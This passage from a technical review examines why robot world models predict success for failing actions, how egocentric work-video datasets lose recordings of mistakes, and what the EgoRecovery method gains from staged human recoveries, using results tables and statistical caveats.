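Better prediction hasn't yet led to better control. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, so training it on failures can teach it to repeat them. In a simulated kitchen, a version trained on altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before, and closed a pair of doors in 23, down from 30. When the researchers stopped training it to predict the failed actions, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the doors all 30 times, but its success-failure gap was only about half as large. Using the predicted values to choose among several possible actions didn't clearly help either.

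FACT, which Peng, Liang and colleagues published in 2026, brings failed attempts into the training of a model that predicts both actions and outcomes, and masks part of the training signal for those attempts. *World Models Dream of Success* doesn't compare CureWM with it, so it is unclear whether building failures in this way works better than repairing a finished model. (Researchers also use world models to help robots correct their own failures.)

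### The robot-arm tests

The hardware tests used Ctrl-World, which generates video but no value estimate. The researchers compared the end of each generated video with recordings of the real success and failure, and counted the video as optimistic if its ending was closer to the success. After the model had adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup, it generated optimistic videos for 65 of 71 failures.

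One copy then trained further on 31 ordinary successful runs. The CureWM copy trained on the same runs plus 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs. Across two tests with 30 failing sequences in total, the first copy was optimistic 27 times and the CureWM copy 10 times. Adding only the 24 successful altered runs to the first copy's training did not change its optimism in the first test, so the failures seem to have been necessary.

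Three people also watched videos from the first test without seeing the real outcomes. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 failing actions appeared to succeed in videos from the model before this further training, and none did in videos from the CureWM copy. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6, so it overcounted apparent successes for both models but correctly found fewer for the CureWM copy.

The CureWM copy was trained on nearly five times as many recordings, which may account for part of its advantage. Training on altered cup runs also didn't help when the robot had to pick up a cube, although training on altered cube runs helped a little. Developers might therefore need to stage failures for each new task, which would be expensive on real hardware.

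### Prophet's realistic failures

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a world model that seems not to need this treatment. Prophet generates 20 frames of video from a starting image and 20 robot actions, then continues from the last frame. After further training on only the successful demonstrations in BRIDGE, a set of real robot recordings, it still produced realistic failures, such as a gripper that stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

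Zhang and colleagues used Prophet as a practice ground for robot policies. A policy attempts a task several times inside the model, and a separate AI model gives each attempt a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy then learns from

(R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R + a small constant).

If every attempt in the group succeeds, the top line is zero and the policy learns nothing. After this practice, the success rates of three policies on a real robot arm rose by 25 to 30 percentage points, in one case from 52% to 82%. Prophet must therefore have generated both failures and successes, and they must have matched what happens on a real robot to some extent. The improvement doesn't show how often Prophet predicted success for actions that would fail, since a model can be wrong quite often and still provide a useful signal.

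The two sets of findings may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues show examples of failures but don't count how often Prophet predicts success for an action that would fail. Before its repair, Cosmos Policy also gave low values to about a fifth of the failing sequences in LIBERO-Goal, so someone looking for correct predictions of failure could have found many.

The kind of failure probably matters too. When a gripper stops short, the mistake is visible in the arm's path, and the model only has to draw the arm where the commands put it. A weak grip leaves the path unchanged, so the model has to predict what happens at contact. The LIBERO-Goal results support this explanation. Even without CureWM, the model scored an AUROC of 0.88 on arms that overshot the object, but only 0.45 on weak grips. The MiraBench results fit less well, because human raters found optimism in 73% of the overshoot clips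 and 66% of the weak-grip clips.

Another possible explanation is that Prophet saw more varied actions. Before BRIDGE, it trained on several large robot collections, including two sets of "play" data, in which operators typically try things out instead of repeating one fixed task. Such data may show different actions taken from similar situations, as the argument about matched pairs requires. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Training on a large robot collection also doesn't always prevent the problem, since Ctrl-World trained on DROID, one of the same collections, and still predicted success for failing actions.

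Some of the difference may also come from measuring values instead of images. Before its repair, Cosmos Policy gave optimistic values to 71% of one group of 231 failures, but its images looked like success in only 58%. It could apparently generate images of a failure and still score it as a success. Prophet generates only images, and another model scores them.

Prophet's data also included corrections by operators, who occasionally adjusted an object's position partway through recording a demonstration on their own robot. Prophet sometimes generated similar adjustments while a policy was training in it. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a sign of how closely the model reflects the recordings, but a policy trained this way could come to depend on help that it won't get when it runs without an operator.

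### Which models learned from internet video

None of the models with known training histories learned from robot data alone.

| Model | Early training | Later robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 and 2.2 | Internet video | None |
| DreamDojo | General video, then video of people | GR-1 humanoid robot, in some versions |
| Cosmos Policy | General video | LIBERO or other task data |
| Ctrl-World | General video | DROID, then the test scene |
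| Prophet | General video | Large robot collections, then BRIDGE or other task data |
| Happy Horse and Kling | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Wan 2.2, which had no robot training, preserved only 56% of the failures in MiraBench, so optimism can arise from internet video, difficulty in following text, or both. The smaller DreamDojo model preserved fewer failures after training on robot successes, which suggests that those demonstrations can add to the problem. None of the three studies trained the same model on edited and unedited versions of the same footage, so they don't show how much of the optimism comes from editing.

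If matched pairs matter more than the number of failures, though, editing may be especially harmful when it removes retries. In the full recording of the bracket job, the woman puts a thin plug in a hole and it spins, then puts a fatter plug in the same hole and it holds. These two attempts are close to one of CureWM's pairs, and nobody had to stage them. The match isn't exact, because the first attempt may have widened the hole, and the camera doesn't record how hard the woman pushed. The ninety-second tutorial keeps only the plug that held, so a model trained on it has no failed attempt to compare with the successful one.

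## Raw first-person recordings of everyday work

A job like the bracket repair is recorded in full only if someone leaves a camera running. Several companies now pay people to film their ordinary work, and developers have trained robots on up to a million hours of first-person video. The people in it aren't performing for an audience and have little reason to hide mistakes, so unscripted first-person video should keep the errors, pauses and retries that editors cut from tutorials.

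Dataset builders tend to hint at this idea without arguing for it. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the workers filmed did not stage tasks or repeat them for the camera, and *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes unscripted work done with people's own tools and materials. But *RoboCap-10k* recommends its footage mainly for its accurate measurements of head and hand positions, and *HubEgo-100K* mainly for its variety of people, places and tasks. Neither paper lists mistakes as a strength of its footage. Both teams also cut and filter the footage before releasing it, so most of what they publish is no longer raw.

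### From home kitchens to paid shifts

Researchers collected this kind of video to study human activity well before companies collected it to train robots. EPIC-KITCHENS, first released in 2018, shows people going about unscripted activities in their own kitchens. Ego4D, from 2022, covers daily life in nine countries and includes bakers, carpenters and mechanics. Both come with written narrations of what the camera wearer did. A narrator may mention a dropped spoon, but the narrations don't label failures.

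An experiment with Ego4D also gave developers a reason to filter. Lin Long and colleagues, cited by Amirian and colleagues, trained a robot policy on robot data together with clips from 3,976 hours of Ego4D. The policy performed slightly worse than one trained on robot data alone. When Long's team kept only the 975 hours with a steady camera and visible hands, it performed slightly better. The differences were only one or two percentage points, so this is weak evidence that keeping all the footage can make a policy worse.

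The newer collections are much larger, and most of them show people at work.

| Dataset | Hours released | People filmed |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 people in their own kitchens |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people in daily life |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Factory workers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual workers |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 10,000 of a planned 100,000 | People in homes, shops and industry |
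| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Employees on paid shifts in 11 countries |
| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 of a planned 100,000 | 12,227 paid contributors |

The company Build AI released Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K. It reports averages of 4.7 and 7.1 hours per worker, respectively, which implies about 2,100 and 14,200 workers. The footage shows factory workers doing their jobs, so it is unlikely to be scripted. Egocentric-100K has by far the most hours, but its images are only 456 pixels wide, so a loose screw would cover just a few pixels.

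EgoSuite-Open100K combines head and wrist cameras and records the positions of the hands and body. The wrist cameras could help with studying failures, because they may show a slip that the hand hides from the head camera. Hughes and colleagues don't class the dataset as mainly occupational work, and their comparison doesn't cover whether its tasks were scripted.

None of these collections appears to count or label failures. Tables by Hughes and colleagues and by Amirian and colleagues each compare about a dozen datasets, with columns for cameras and settings but none for mistakes. RoboCap-10k's captions cover the setting, the task and the physical action. HubEgo-100K adds a difficulty rating, but a difficult task doesn't necessarily go wrong. AI models wrote the captions in both datasets, and a caption such as "wipes a glass beaker" would fit whether the person succeeded on the first attempt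 or the third.

### How companies commission and select the footage

For RoboCap-10k, a local organiser in each country recruited firms whose employees agreed to wear a hat with six cameras during shifts of 6 to 12 hours. The employees received extra pay. Hughes and colleagues state that nobody uses the footage to judge an individual's performance, which should make workers less anxious about recording a mistake. The hats stay at the workplace, and staff collect the recordings every one to three days.

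Trained annotators then cut the recordings into episodes, each showing one person doing one recognisable task in one place. They leave out idle time, walking between work points, and blocked or unstable views. A second person reviews every cut. Each episode must last at least ten seconds, with both hands tracked.

The median episode in the finished RoboCap-10k dataset lasts 17.8 seconds, slightly less than the 19-second median in ZEGO, even though ZEGO's clips came from web video and RoboCap-10k's came from continuous shifts. Removing the video editor did little to lengthen the clips because the dataset builders made their own cuts. As in ZEGO, a stretch of corrective work between two cuts is dropped if it is shorter than the ten-second minimum.

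Hub Labs, the company behind HubEgo-100K, asks individuals to record a named task with a phone mounted on their head, but doesn't tell them how to do the task. The median contributor supplied 21 minutes of the released footage. Software keeps only the stretches in which the contributor's hands are doing the named task. It also removes long stretches without hands, and cuts out children, other people's faces and private documents. The company then evens out the hours across 56 types of task.

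By an AI model's estimate, 96.9% of the remaining time is on task. Amirian and colleagues present this as a merit, and for most purposes it is, but a person who stops to work out what went wrong may count as off task. HubEgo-100K is still much more likely than RoboCap-10k to include complete recoveries, because its median episode lasts 4.9 minutes and 73% of its hours are in episodes longer than ten minutes. Its files also give each episode's position in the original recording, so researchers can see where the cuts fall and how long the gaps are, but the release doesn't include the removed footage.

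### What more hours have achieved

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that large amounts of this video help robots. Zheng and colleagues trained a VLA to predict how a person's wrists and fingers would move next, using 20,854 hours of egocentric video, most of it from homes, shops, workshops and other everyday places. They added 829 hours from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of people doing tabletop tasks while a headset tracked their fingers. They then trained the VLA further on robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as picking up fruit with tongs and moving liquid with a syringe.

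They repeated this with smaller amounts of human video. The average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, where 1 means that the robot completed every step. The error in predicting hand movements in new human video followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D),

where L is the mean squared error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D as a number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to about 0.015 over the range they tested, and each doubling of the video lowers it by about 0.002.

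The task scores measure progress but give little information about recovery. In the tongs task, a robot earns points for grasping the tongs, picking up the fruit, putting it in a basket and returning the tongs, so one that dropped the fruit and tried again could score as much as one that never dropped it.

Dyna Robotics (2026) trained Dyna-2 on over a million hours of egocentric video to predict future video and actions together. According to gmagazine, which summarises the company's technical report, Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and each source's share of the data stayed the same across sizes. The company then gave each version up to ten hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks and scored it on real robots.

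| Human video | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 53% | 90% | 50% |

The lockbox result is neither smooth nor predictable, although the company describes the overall improvement as both. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox task accounts for more than six of the last eight points gained in the average. The other 13 tasks together barely improved between 100,000 hours and a million, although the model with the most video was still the best on nine of the 14.

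Dyna ran and scored these tests itself. topicqueue notes in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that the company has released neither the model nor the training videos, which came from its data partners and its own operations. But other teams have found the same general trend. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), for example, a policy completed 69.5% of simulated tasks without egocentric video, 71.2% with 100 hours of it and 80.0% with 10,000 hours.

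### Why these results don't isolate mistakes

A larger collection contains more mistakes, but also more people, rooms, tools and techniques. Dyna's careful sampling keeps the mix of activities the same as its training sets grow. If recoveries make up 1% of the footage, the smallest set has ten hours of them and the largest has 10,000. The hours of every other activity also grow a thousandfold, so which activities helped can't be determined from the results.

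Researchers disagree on what drives the improvement. *HumanScale* (2026) found steady gains from 100 to 5,000 hours and attributed them to the diversity of the footage. But when Long and colleagues kept the number of Ego4D clips fixed, they found no consistent benefit from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone.

Differences in training time can also distort the comparison. The smaller versions of EgoScale began to overfit, meaning they got better at predicting their training videos but not new ones. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of five amounts of human video, from none to 7,831 hours, using the same robot data and number of training steps. Its robots improved with each increase. Extra training can't explain those gains, but each increase adds everything in the footage at once, so the results don't show which content helped.

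One of Dyna's experiments varied only the amount of video without action labels. The company kept the labelled video fixed at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video. The model's error in predicting robot actions fell from 0.340 to 0.120, although its error on human actions didn't improve. So video can help even without action labels, and a recovery that is visible only in what happens to the objects might still be useful. Dyna didn't compare videos with and without recoveries.

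Training on more hours of video may also improve a model's knowledge of failures less than its knowledge of hands. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained world models on 300 to 30,000 hours of video from about 14,000 people. They compared the shapes of the hands and objects in each predicted video with those in the real one. Both became more accurate with more data, but the objects remained much less accurate than the hands. In one example, the model placed the hands almost exactly right but showed the paper they were folding with the wrong shape throughout.

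Many failures show up mainly in the object. A hand turns the screwdriver much the same way whether the wall plug grips or spins, at least for the first few turns. A model that predicts the hand well and the plug badly could therefore learn little from a recording of the mistake. Dong and colleagues improved the predictions of objects somewhat by focusing training more on them and less on the background, but a large gap remained.

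### Natural movement and movement staged for robots

Many developers who train one policy on both human video and robot data use videos in which people deliberately move like the robot. Everyday footage is harder to use because people's natural movements differ from the way a robot does a task. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) call this difference the motion gap in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* If a policy learns both kinds of movement as solutions to the same problem, they can contradict each other.

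Li and colleagues experimented with 532 cooking videos from Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of people filmed with a head camera and several fixed cameras. The extra views let them calculate accurate 3D positions for the right hand across 28 hours of footage. They used these videos as a stand-in for internet video because the cooks moved naturally and weren't doing the robot's tasks. But the videos are raw recordings, not edited tutorials, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of cuts.

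The team trained policies for six robot tasks, including stacking, pouring and pulling, then tested them with new objects and backgrounds.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 points |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 points |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 points |

The human video helped most when robot data were scarce. The gain also depended on letting parts of the network specialise. With 150 demonstrations, a policy that processed human and robot actions with the same components succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts. Accurate hand positions mattered too. The success rate was 24.7% when the team estimated them from the head camera alone, as most internet video would require.

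Li and colleagues also replaced the cooking videos with 145 hours of EgoDex, which people had recorded in a lab. The success rate fell to 19.4%, even though there was five times as much footage. They suggest that this is because the cooking videos show more varied scenes. They didn't study mistakes, and the two datasets also differ in their tasks, cameras and movements, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cooks' mistakes helped.

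In five of the six tasks, every failure the researchers examined from the policy trained without human video was a near miss, in which the robot reached the object but was off by a few centimetres. Adding human video prevented many of these failures, but the success rates can't show whether the robot became more accurate on its first attempt or learned to adjust after missing.

### How mistakes can go missing without an editor

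Even a complete recording of a shift may contain few mistakes if the worker is good at the job. Machine sewing makes up 15% of RoboCap-10k, more than any other kind of work, and someone who has sewn the same seam thousands of times will rarely make a serious mistake. More than a third of the dataset's 2,000 tasks, such as sorting groundnuts, have a single step and need no training. A beginner would probably produce more failures per hour, but companies want competent work.

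The size of the collections partly makes up for this. If a worker makes one mistake an hour and takes ten seconds to fix it, 10,000 hours will contain 10,000 recoveries, or about 28 hours of footage. That is still under 0.3% of the total, so somebody would need to pick out the recoveries before training, as with Medal's clips.

Some skilled work involves frequent retries. A technician repairing a phone may replace a part, switch the phone on, find that it still doesn't work and try something else. HubEgo-100K has 818 hours of repair and maintenance, and repair services make up 11.5% of the main EgoScale footage. This footage is probably a better place to look for long recoveries than footage of sewing or packing, although the technician is often correcting a fault that somebody else caused.

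Skilled workers also make many small corrections without stopping. Somebody sewing a hem keeps their hands moving as they straighten the cloth, so rules against idle time won't remove the correction. Such corrections are close to the examples ALVINN needed of steering back from the edge of the road, and raw footage probably contains many of them. The rules are most likely to remove longer recoveries, in which a person stops, thinks and goes to fetch something.

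Sudden recoveries may also be lost because they are hard to track. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that fast movement and blocked views are underrepresented in RoboCap-10k because the software can't track hands reliably in those conditions. A worker who lunges to catch a falling jar creates both conditions. The remaining tracking errors are worst where the fingers grip an object, which is often where a failure starts.

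Contributors may also select their own footage. A RoboCap worker wears the hat during a shift and has little opportunity to choose between takes, but a HubEgo contributor starts and stops recording on a phone and can leave out a video of a ruined haircut. If the company pays only for recordings that pass its checks, contributors will learn to avoid long pauses and messy work. Nobody can count the recordings that people deleted before submitting. Both groups know that they are being filmed and may take more care than usual.

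### An experiment on recoveries alone

To measure the effect of recoveries, researchers would need two training sets that differ in little else. They could build them from the same raw recordings:

1. People watch the recordings and mark where each failure began, when the person noticed it and where the recovery ended. (Some smaller datasets already mark people's mistakes, which would save part of this work.)
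2. For the first training set, the researchers cut out the failures and recoveries. For the second, they cut out the same number of ordinary stretches, with the same lengths. Otherwise the policy might respond to the cuts themselves.
3. They fill the gaps in both sets with successful work by the same people on the same tasks, so the sets have equal hours and similar variety.
4. They train identical policies on the two sets, with the same robot data and number of steps, as in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*.
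5. They start each robot from normal positions and from failed states, such as a cup on its side or a jammed key, and count how often it completes the task.

A third training set could keep the failures but remove the recoveries. If a policy trained on it performed as well as one trained on both failures and recoveries, the benefit would be coming from seeing failed states, and the corrective actions would matter less.

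Recoveries that make up 0.3% of the footage would probably have too small an effect to measure, so the researchers should also make a version with a higher proportion. The 28 hours of recoveries in the example above could be a tenth of a 280-hour training set. The researchers could also have people stage recoveries.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the recovery rate from 30% to 40%, the tests would need about 350 attempts with each policy. That is feasible, since Li and colleagues planned 60 attempts for each of six tasks in their main comparison, or 360 per policy type. The marking would be harder, because someone has to watch many hours of competent sewing to find the moments when it goes wrong.

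Nobody appears to have published this experiment. If the policy trained with recoveries did better only from failed states, that would be good evidence that the recoveries had helped. If the two policies did equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because the robot might already have learned from its own demonstrations how to recover, or the human recoveries might have been useful but too different from anything its gripper could do.

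## EgoRecovery: human recoveries recorded on purpose

It is quicker to set up a failure and film the fix with a head camera than to search thousands of hours of competent work for a few recoveries. EgoRecovery, published in July 2026, introduced a training method that used such recordings for four tabletop tasks, and tested whether they helped a two-armed robot recover from similar failures. Ye and colleagues, who surveyed robot data the same month, found that failure data was still limited in scale and poorly organised.

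The experiment tests the fourth link in the chain, the claim that footage with recoveries would make agents less brittle. It uses purpose-made egocentric video and teleoperated robot data, so it doesn't concern edited internet video.

### Four tasks, each with a staged failure

| Task | Goal | Staged failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cup brush | Insert a brush into a tube | One arm holds the brush and the other the tube, after an insertion that missed |
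| Table sweep | Sweep rubbish into a dustpan and tip it into a bin | Some rubbish is still on the table after a sweep |
| Round disk | Seat a disk in a groove | The disk is near the groove but out of line with it |
| Cube stack | Put a yellow cube on a green one | The arm is above the green cube after a failed placement, with the yellow cube in its grip or within reach |

The researchers recorded successes and recoveries by both robots and people. Operators teleoperated the robot, and the people wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. A recovery recording begins in the failed state, so it contains no mistake for a policy to copy. It shows the failed state and the corrective action, both of which an editor might cut from the bracket job. It can't show a person discovering the problem, and probably shows little hesitation, because the person knew about the failure before the recording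 started.

The researchers gave each policy two scores, one from 20 normal starts per task and one from 20 failed states per task, using the same starts for every policy. The robot had five minutes and could retry without limit, with some exceptions, such as tipping out the dustpan only once. In most tasks the result had to stay in place for three seconds. The trial counted as a failure if the robot returned to its initial pose to start over. This rule stops a policy from passing by erasing the failure, but it also penalises starting over, which might be sensible in a real kitchen.

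### What each kind of recording added

All the policies trained on 50 robot successes per task. The table shows what the researchers added and the average results over the four tasks.

| Added to the 50 robot successes | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
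| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same recordings, with the full EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The two zeros are surprising, because the failed states are close to ordinary ones. A robot holding a brush beside a tube is partway through a task it can sometimes complete, yet it failed in all 80 trials. This may be because the successful demonstrations show only what to do after an attempt has worked. After a sweep, they presumably go on to tipping out the dustpan, which fails the trial if rubbish is still on the table. Whatever the cause, the result is good evidence for the second and third links in the case of success-only robot data.

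Human recoveries alone brought only 7 successes in 80 trials, whereas 50 robot recoveries brought 42 (52.5%). The robot recoveries also doubled the amount of robot data, and the researchers didn't test a policy trained on 100 robot successes, so some of the improvement in trials from normal starts may come from having more data. More data is less likely to explain the jump from 0% to 52.5%, since 300 human successes had left that score at zero.

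Once the robot recoveries were in the training data, adding either kind of human footage helped. The score on trials starting from failed states rose to 65.0% with human successes and to 71.2% with human recoveries. The difference is five trials in 80, which could easily be chance. So when the data were simply mixed together, most of the benefit of the human recordings may have come from showing more of the task, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

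The evidence that the recoveries themselves help is stronger when the method stays the same and only their number changes. With the full method and 50 robot recoveries, increasing the human recoveries from 200 to 800 raised the score from 75.0% to 90.0%. With 20 robot recoveries, increasing them from 100 to 600 raised it from 52.5% to 75.0%. Human successes had a smaller effect. In a plain mixture, increasing them from 200 to 800 raised the score from 58.8% to 68.8%.

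### Encoding a correction without copying the motion

A robot can't simply repeat what the person's hand did. Li and colleagues found that human video helped far more when some parts of the network specialised in the human body and others in the robot's.

EgoRecovery therefore follows a design from *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for training one policy on many kinds of robot. Each body has its own input and output layers, and all bodies share the middle of the network, called the trunk. EgoRecovery's human output layers learn only from hand movements, and its robot output layers only from robot commands.

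In the plain mixture, human recoveries can help the robot only through what they teach the trunk. The full method adds a second route, which the researchers call corrective intent. This is a set of four numbers describing how large the next part of a correction is and how it unfolds over time. Software calculates it from a human or robot recording as follows:

1. It stretches or compresses the recording to 200 evenly spaced points, so that a quick human correction and a slow robot one have the same length.
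2. From a given point, it takes the next 16 points. They cover 8% of the recording, or about 0.4 seconds of a five-second clip.
3. It measures how far the hand or gripper moves during that window and rescales the result, because people and robots make movements of different sizes.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves, and keeps the strengths of the four slowest waves.

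If xₙ is the displacement at point n of the window, counting from 0 to 15, each number is, up to a scaling factor,

cₖ = | Σ xₙ cos(πk(n + ½)/16) |, for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The first number, c₀, reflects the average displacement. A steady slide to one side also gives a large c₁, while a movement out and back gives a large c₂ instead. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each sum counts, so a slide to the left and an equal slide to the right produce the same four numbers. The robot therefore has to learn the direction of a correction from its own recordings, which is probably one reason human recoveries couldn't replace robot ones.

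A coarse summary also makes sense because the hand tracking can be noisy. EgoRecovery uses HaWoR, a program that estimates hand positions from a single camera. Li and colleagues tested the same program and found that errors in its depth estimates could exceed the hand's real movement over one second. Keeping only the slow waves should remove some of this jitter.

The network learns to predict the four numbers from the camera images during a recovery, and the prediction then adjusts the layers that produce the robot's commands. A small part of the network, called a gate, limits this adjustment to situations that need correcting. It estimates the probability that the robot is in a recovery, and nobody tells the robot during a test that something has gone wrong. To train the gate, annotators marked the frame in each clip where the correction ended and ordinary work resumed, starting from a frame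 that software suggested based on movement speed.

The summary fits some tasks better than others. The researchers measured how far apart the distributions of the four numbers were in human and robot recoveries, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). The distance was 0.11 for the disk and 0.21 for the brush. Brush corrections often combine a small shift of the left arm with a larger rotation, which the four numbers leave out because they describe only changes in position. The full method's advantage over the plain mixture was also smallest for the brush, at two extra successes in 20 trials compared with three in each of the other tasks, but these counts are too small to prove much.

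### Removing one part at a time

The researchers trained or ran several altered versions of the method on the same recordings.

| Version | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Plain mixture | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| No training to predict the four numbers | 78.7% | 65.0% |
| The four numbers learned outside corrections too | 75.0% | 55.0% |
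| The four numbers predicted but not used | 76.3% | 65.0% |
| The four numbers set to zero during the test | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Gate always open | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Restricting the four numbers to actual corrections mattered most. In the full method, the network learns them only from windows entirely within a marked correction in which the hand or gripper moves at least a centimetre. Without this restriction, the score from failed states fell to 55.0%, barely above the 52.5% from robot recordings alone. Applying the method to raw recordings would therefore require knowing where each correction starts and ends, which none of the large unscripted datasets label.

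Setting the numbers to zero during the test is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same trained network. The score from failed states dropped by 20 percentage points, and the score from normal starts didn't change. This shows that the robot's recoveries depended on the signal. It is weaker evidence that the signal contained the right information, since a network can also perform badly when it loses an input it has learned to rely on.

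Leaving the gate open lowered the score from normal starts by 10 points and the recovery score by 15. EgoRecovery emphasises the first loss and describes recovery as still competitive, although recovery fell further. It also reports a check of the gate on recordings. In all 30 clips of the brush task, the gate's estimate fell below one half within one frame of the annotator's mark. But every clip begins with the correction, and a simple model given only how far through the clip each frame came was nearly as accurate for the brush and almost perfect for the disk. The robot trials are therefore better evidence that the gate is useful.

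When starting from failed states, four of the five altered versions did worse than the plain mixture, and the fifth did about as well. A developer who implemented the method incompletely could get worse results than one who just combined the recordings.

### Seven seconds per recovery

Human recoveries were about ten times as fast to collect as robot ones. The researchers measured this in accepted recordings per hour of operator time, which included setup, resetting the objects and discarded attempts.

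| Recording | Accepted per hour |
|---|---|
| Robot success | 62 |
| Robot recovery | 49 |
| Human success | 504 |
| Human recovery | 517 |

The 300 human recoveries for one task took about 35 minutes, or seven seconds per usable recovery, while the 50 robot recoveries took about an hour. Staging the failure took people no extra time, but it made robot recordings slower. These times don't include the annotators' work marking the end of each correction, which would lengthen both.

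The researchers then compared training sets that each cost as much as 80 robot recoveries, counting ten human recoveries as one robot recovery.

| Robot recoveries | Human recoveries | Plain mixture, from a failed state | Full method, from a failed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 60.0% (robot only) | Not reported |
| 70 | 100 | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 200 | 65.0% | 76.2% |
| 50 | 300 | 71.2% | 85.0% |
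| 40 | 400 | 66.2% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 500 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 600 | 62.5% | 75.0% |

A developer with 50 robot recoveries and about 35 more minutes could record 30 more robot recoveries and reach 60.0% success, or record 300 human recoveries and reach 85.0% with the full method. The researchers conclude that replacing too many robot recoveries hurts performance. The overall pattern supports them, but the exact peak may be due to chance, since the sets on either side of it had only six or seven fewer successes in 80 trials. Even the mixed set with 20 robot recoveries did better than 80 robot recoveries alone.

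The comparison doesn't include the full method trained on robot recoveries alone, so some of the 25-point advantage over the robot-only policy could come from the method rather than the human footage. Robot recordings also provide the four numbers and the labels for the gate, so the method could have been trained on them.

The tenfold rate may also be unusually high. *RoboPaint* (2026), which describes a system for turning human demonstrations into robot data, compared the two ways of collecting 100 successful demonstrations across six tasks. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for picking up and placing an object, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks. (It counted a demonstration as successful only if nobody dropped or reset anything, so it is another source of success-only data.) At a ratio of five to one, 300 human recoveries would take as long to collect as 60 robot ones. The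 fair comparison would then be with 110 robot recoveries, which the researchers didn't test. If robot recoveries beyond 80 helped as much as those between 50 and 80 did, 110 would reach about 67%, still well short of the full method.

### How much the result supports

The scores for single tasks are very uncertain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, warns that 20 trials per method are too few to statistically distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. It recommends the Wilson interval, a range of plausible success rates that still works when every trial fails. On the disk task, the full method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, which gives an interval of 64% to 95%, and the plain mixture succeeded in 14 of 20, which gives 48% to 85%.

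Combining the four tasks gives 80 trials and narrower ranges of 76% to 91% for the full method and 60% to 80% for the plain mixture. Chance could just barely explain that difference. The differences between the full method and robot recoveries alone, and between robot recoveries and none, are much too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers trained each policy only once, and these ranges don't cover the variation between training runs.

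The test also stayed close to the training data. The failed states differed in detail from those in the recordings but were of the same four kinds. For example, a policy trained on cases where the brush missed the tube was tested on other cases where it missed. Some worse failures, such as knocking the tube over or moving the green cube, ended a trial at once. The researchers say that human recoveries don't replace robot data for picking an object up again, handling contact or learning an entirely new kind of recovery.

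A larger policy might give different results. Wang and colleagues list 12.6 million parameters for a trunk with EgoRecovery's dimensions, whereas a VLA commonly has billions and has already been trained on large amounts of web and robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that how much a robot gains from human video depends on this earlier training. The researchers filmed people in homes, with objects and on tasks that the robot data didn't cover. A model with little or no earlier robot training gained nothing from the video. After broad training on many robots, adding the video raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%.

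Kareer and colleagues' result suggests that a large model might get more than 8.8% from human recoveries alone, though they didn't study recoveries. A large model might also need human recoveries less if its earlier training already included corrections.

Even a small policy benefited from human video, probably in part because the people and the robot did the same tasks and corrected the same kinds of failure. *EgoVerse* (2026), a study of human video across several laboratories and robots, found that adding more human video helped only when the training data also included human and robot recordings of the same tasks in similar settings. Here, the 50 robot recoveries seem to provide the matching robot recordings.

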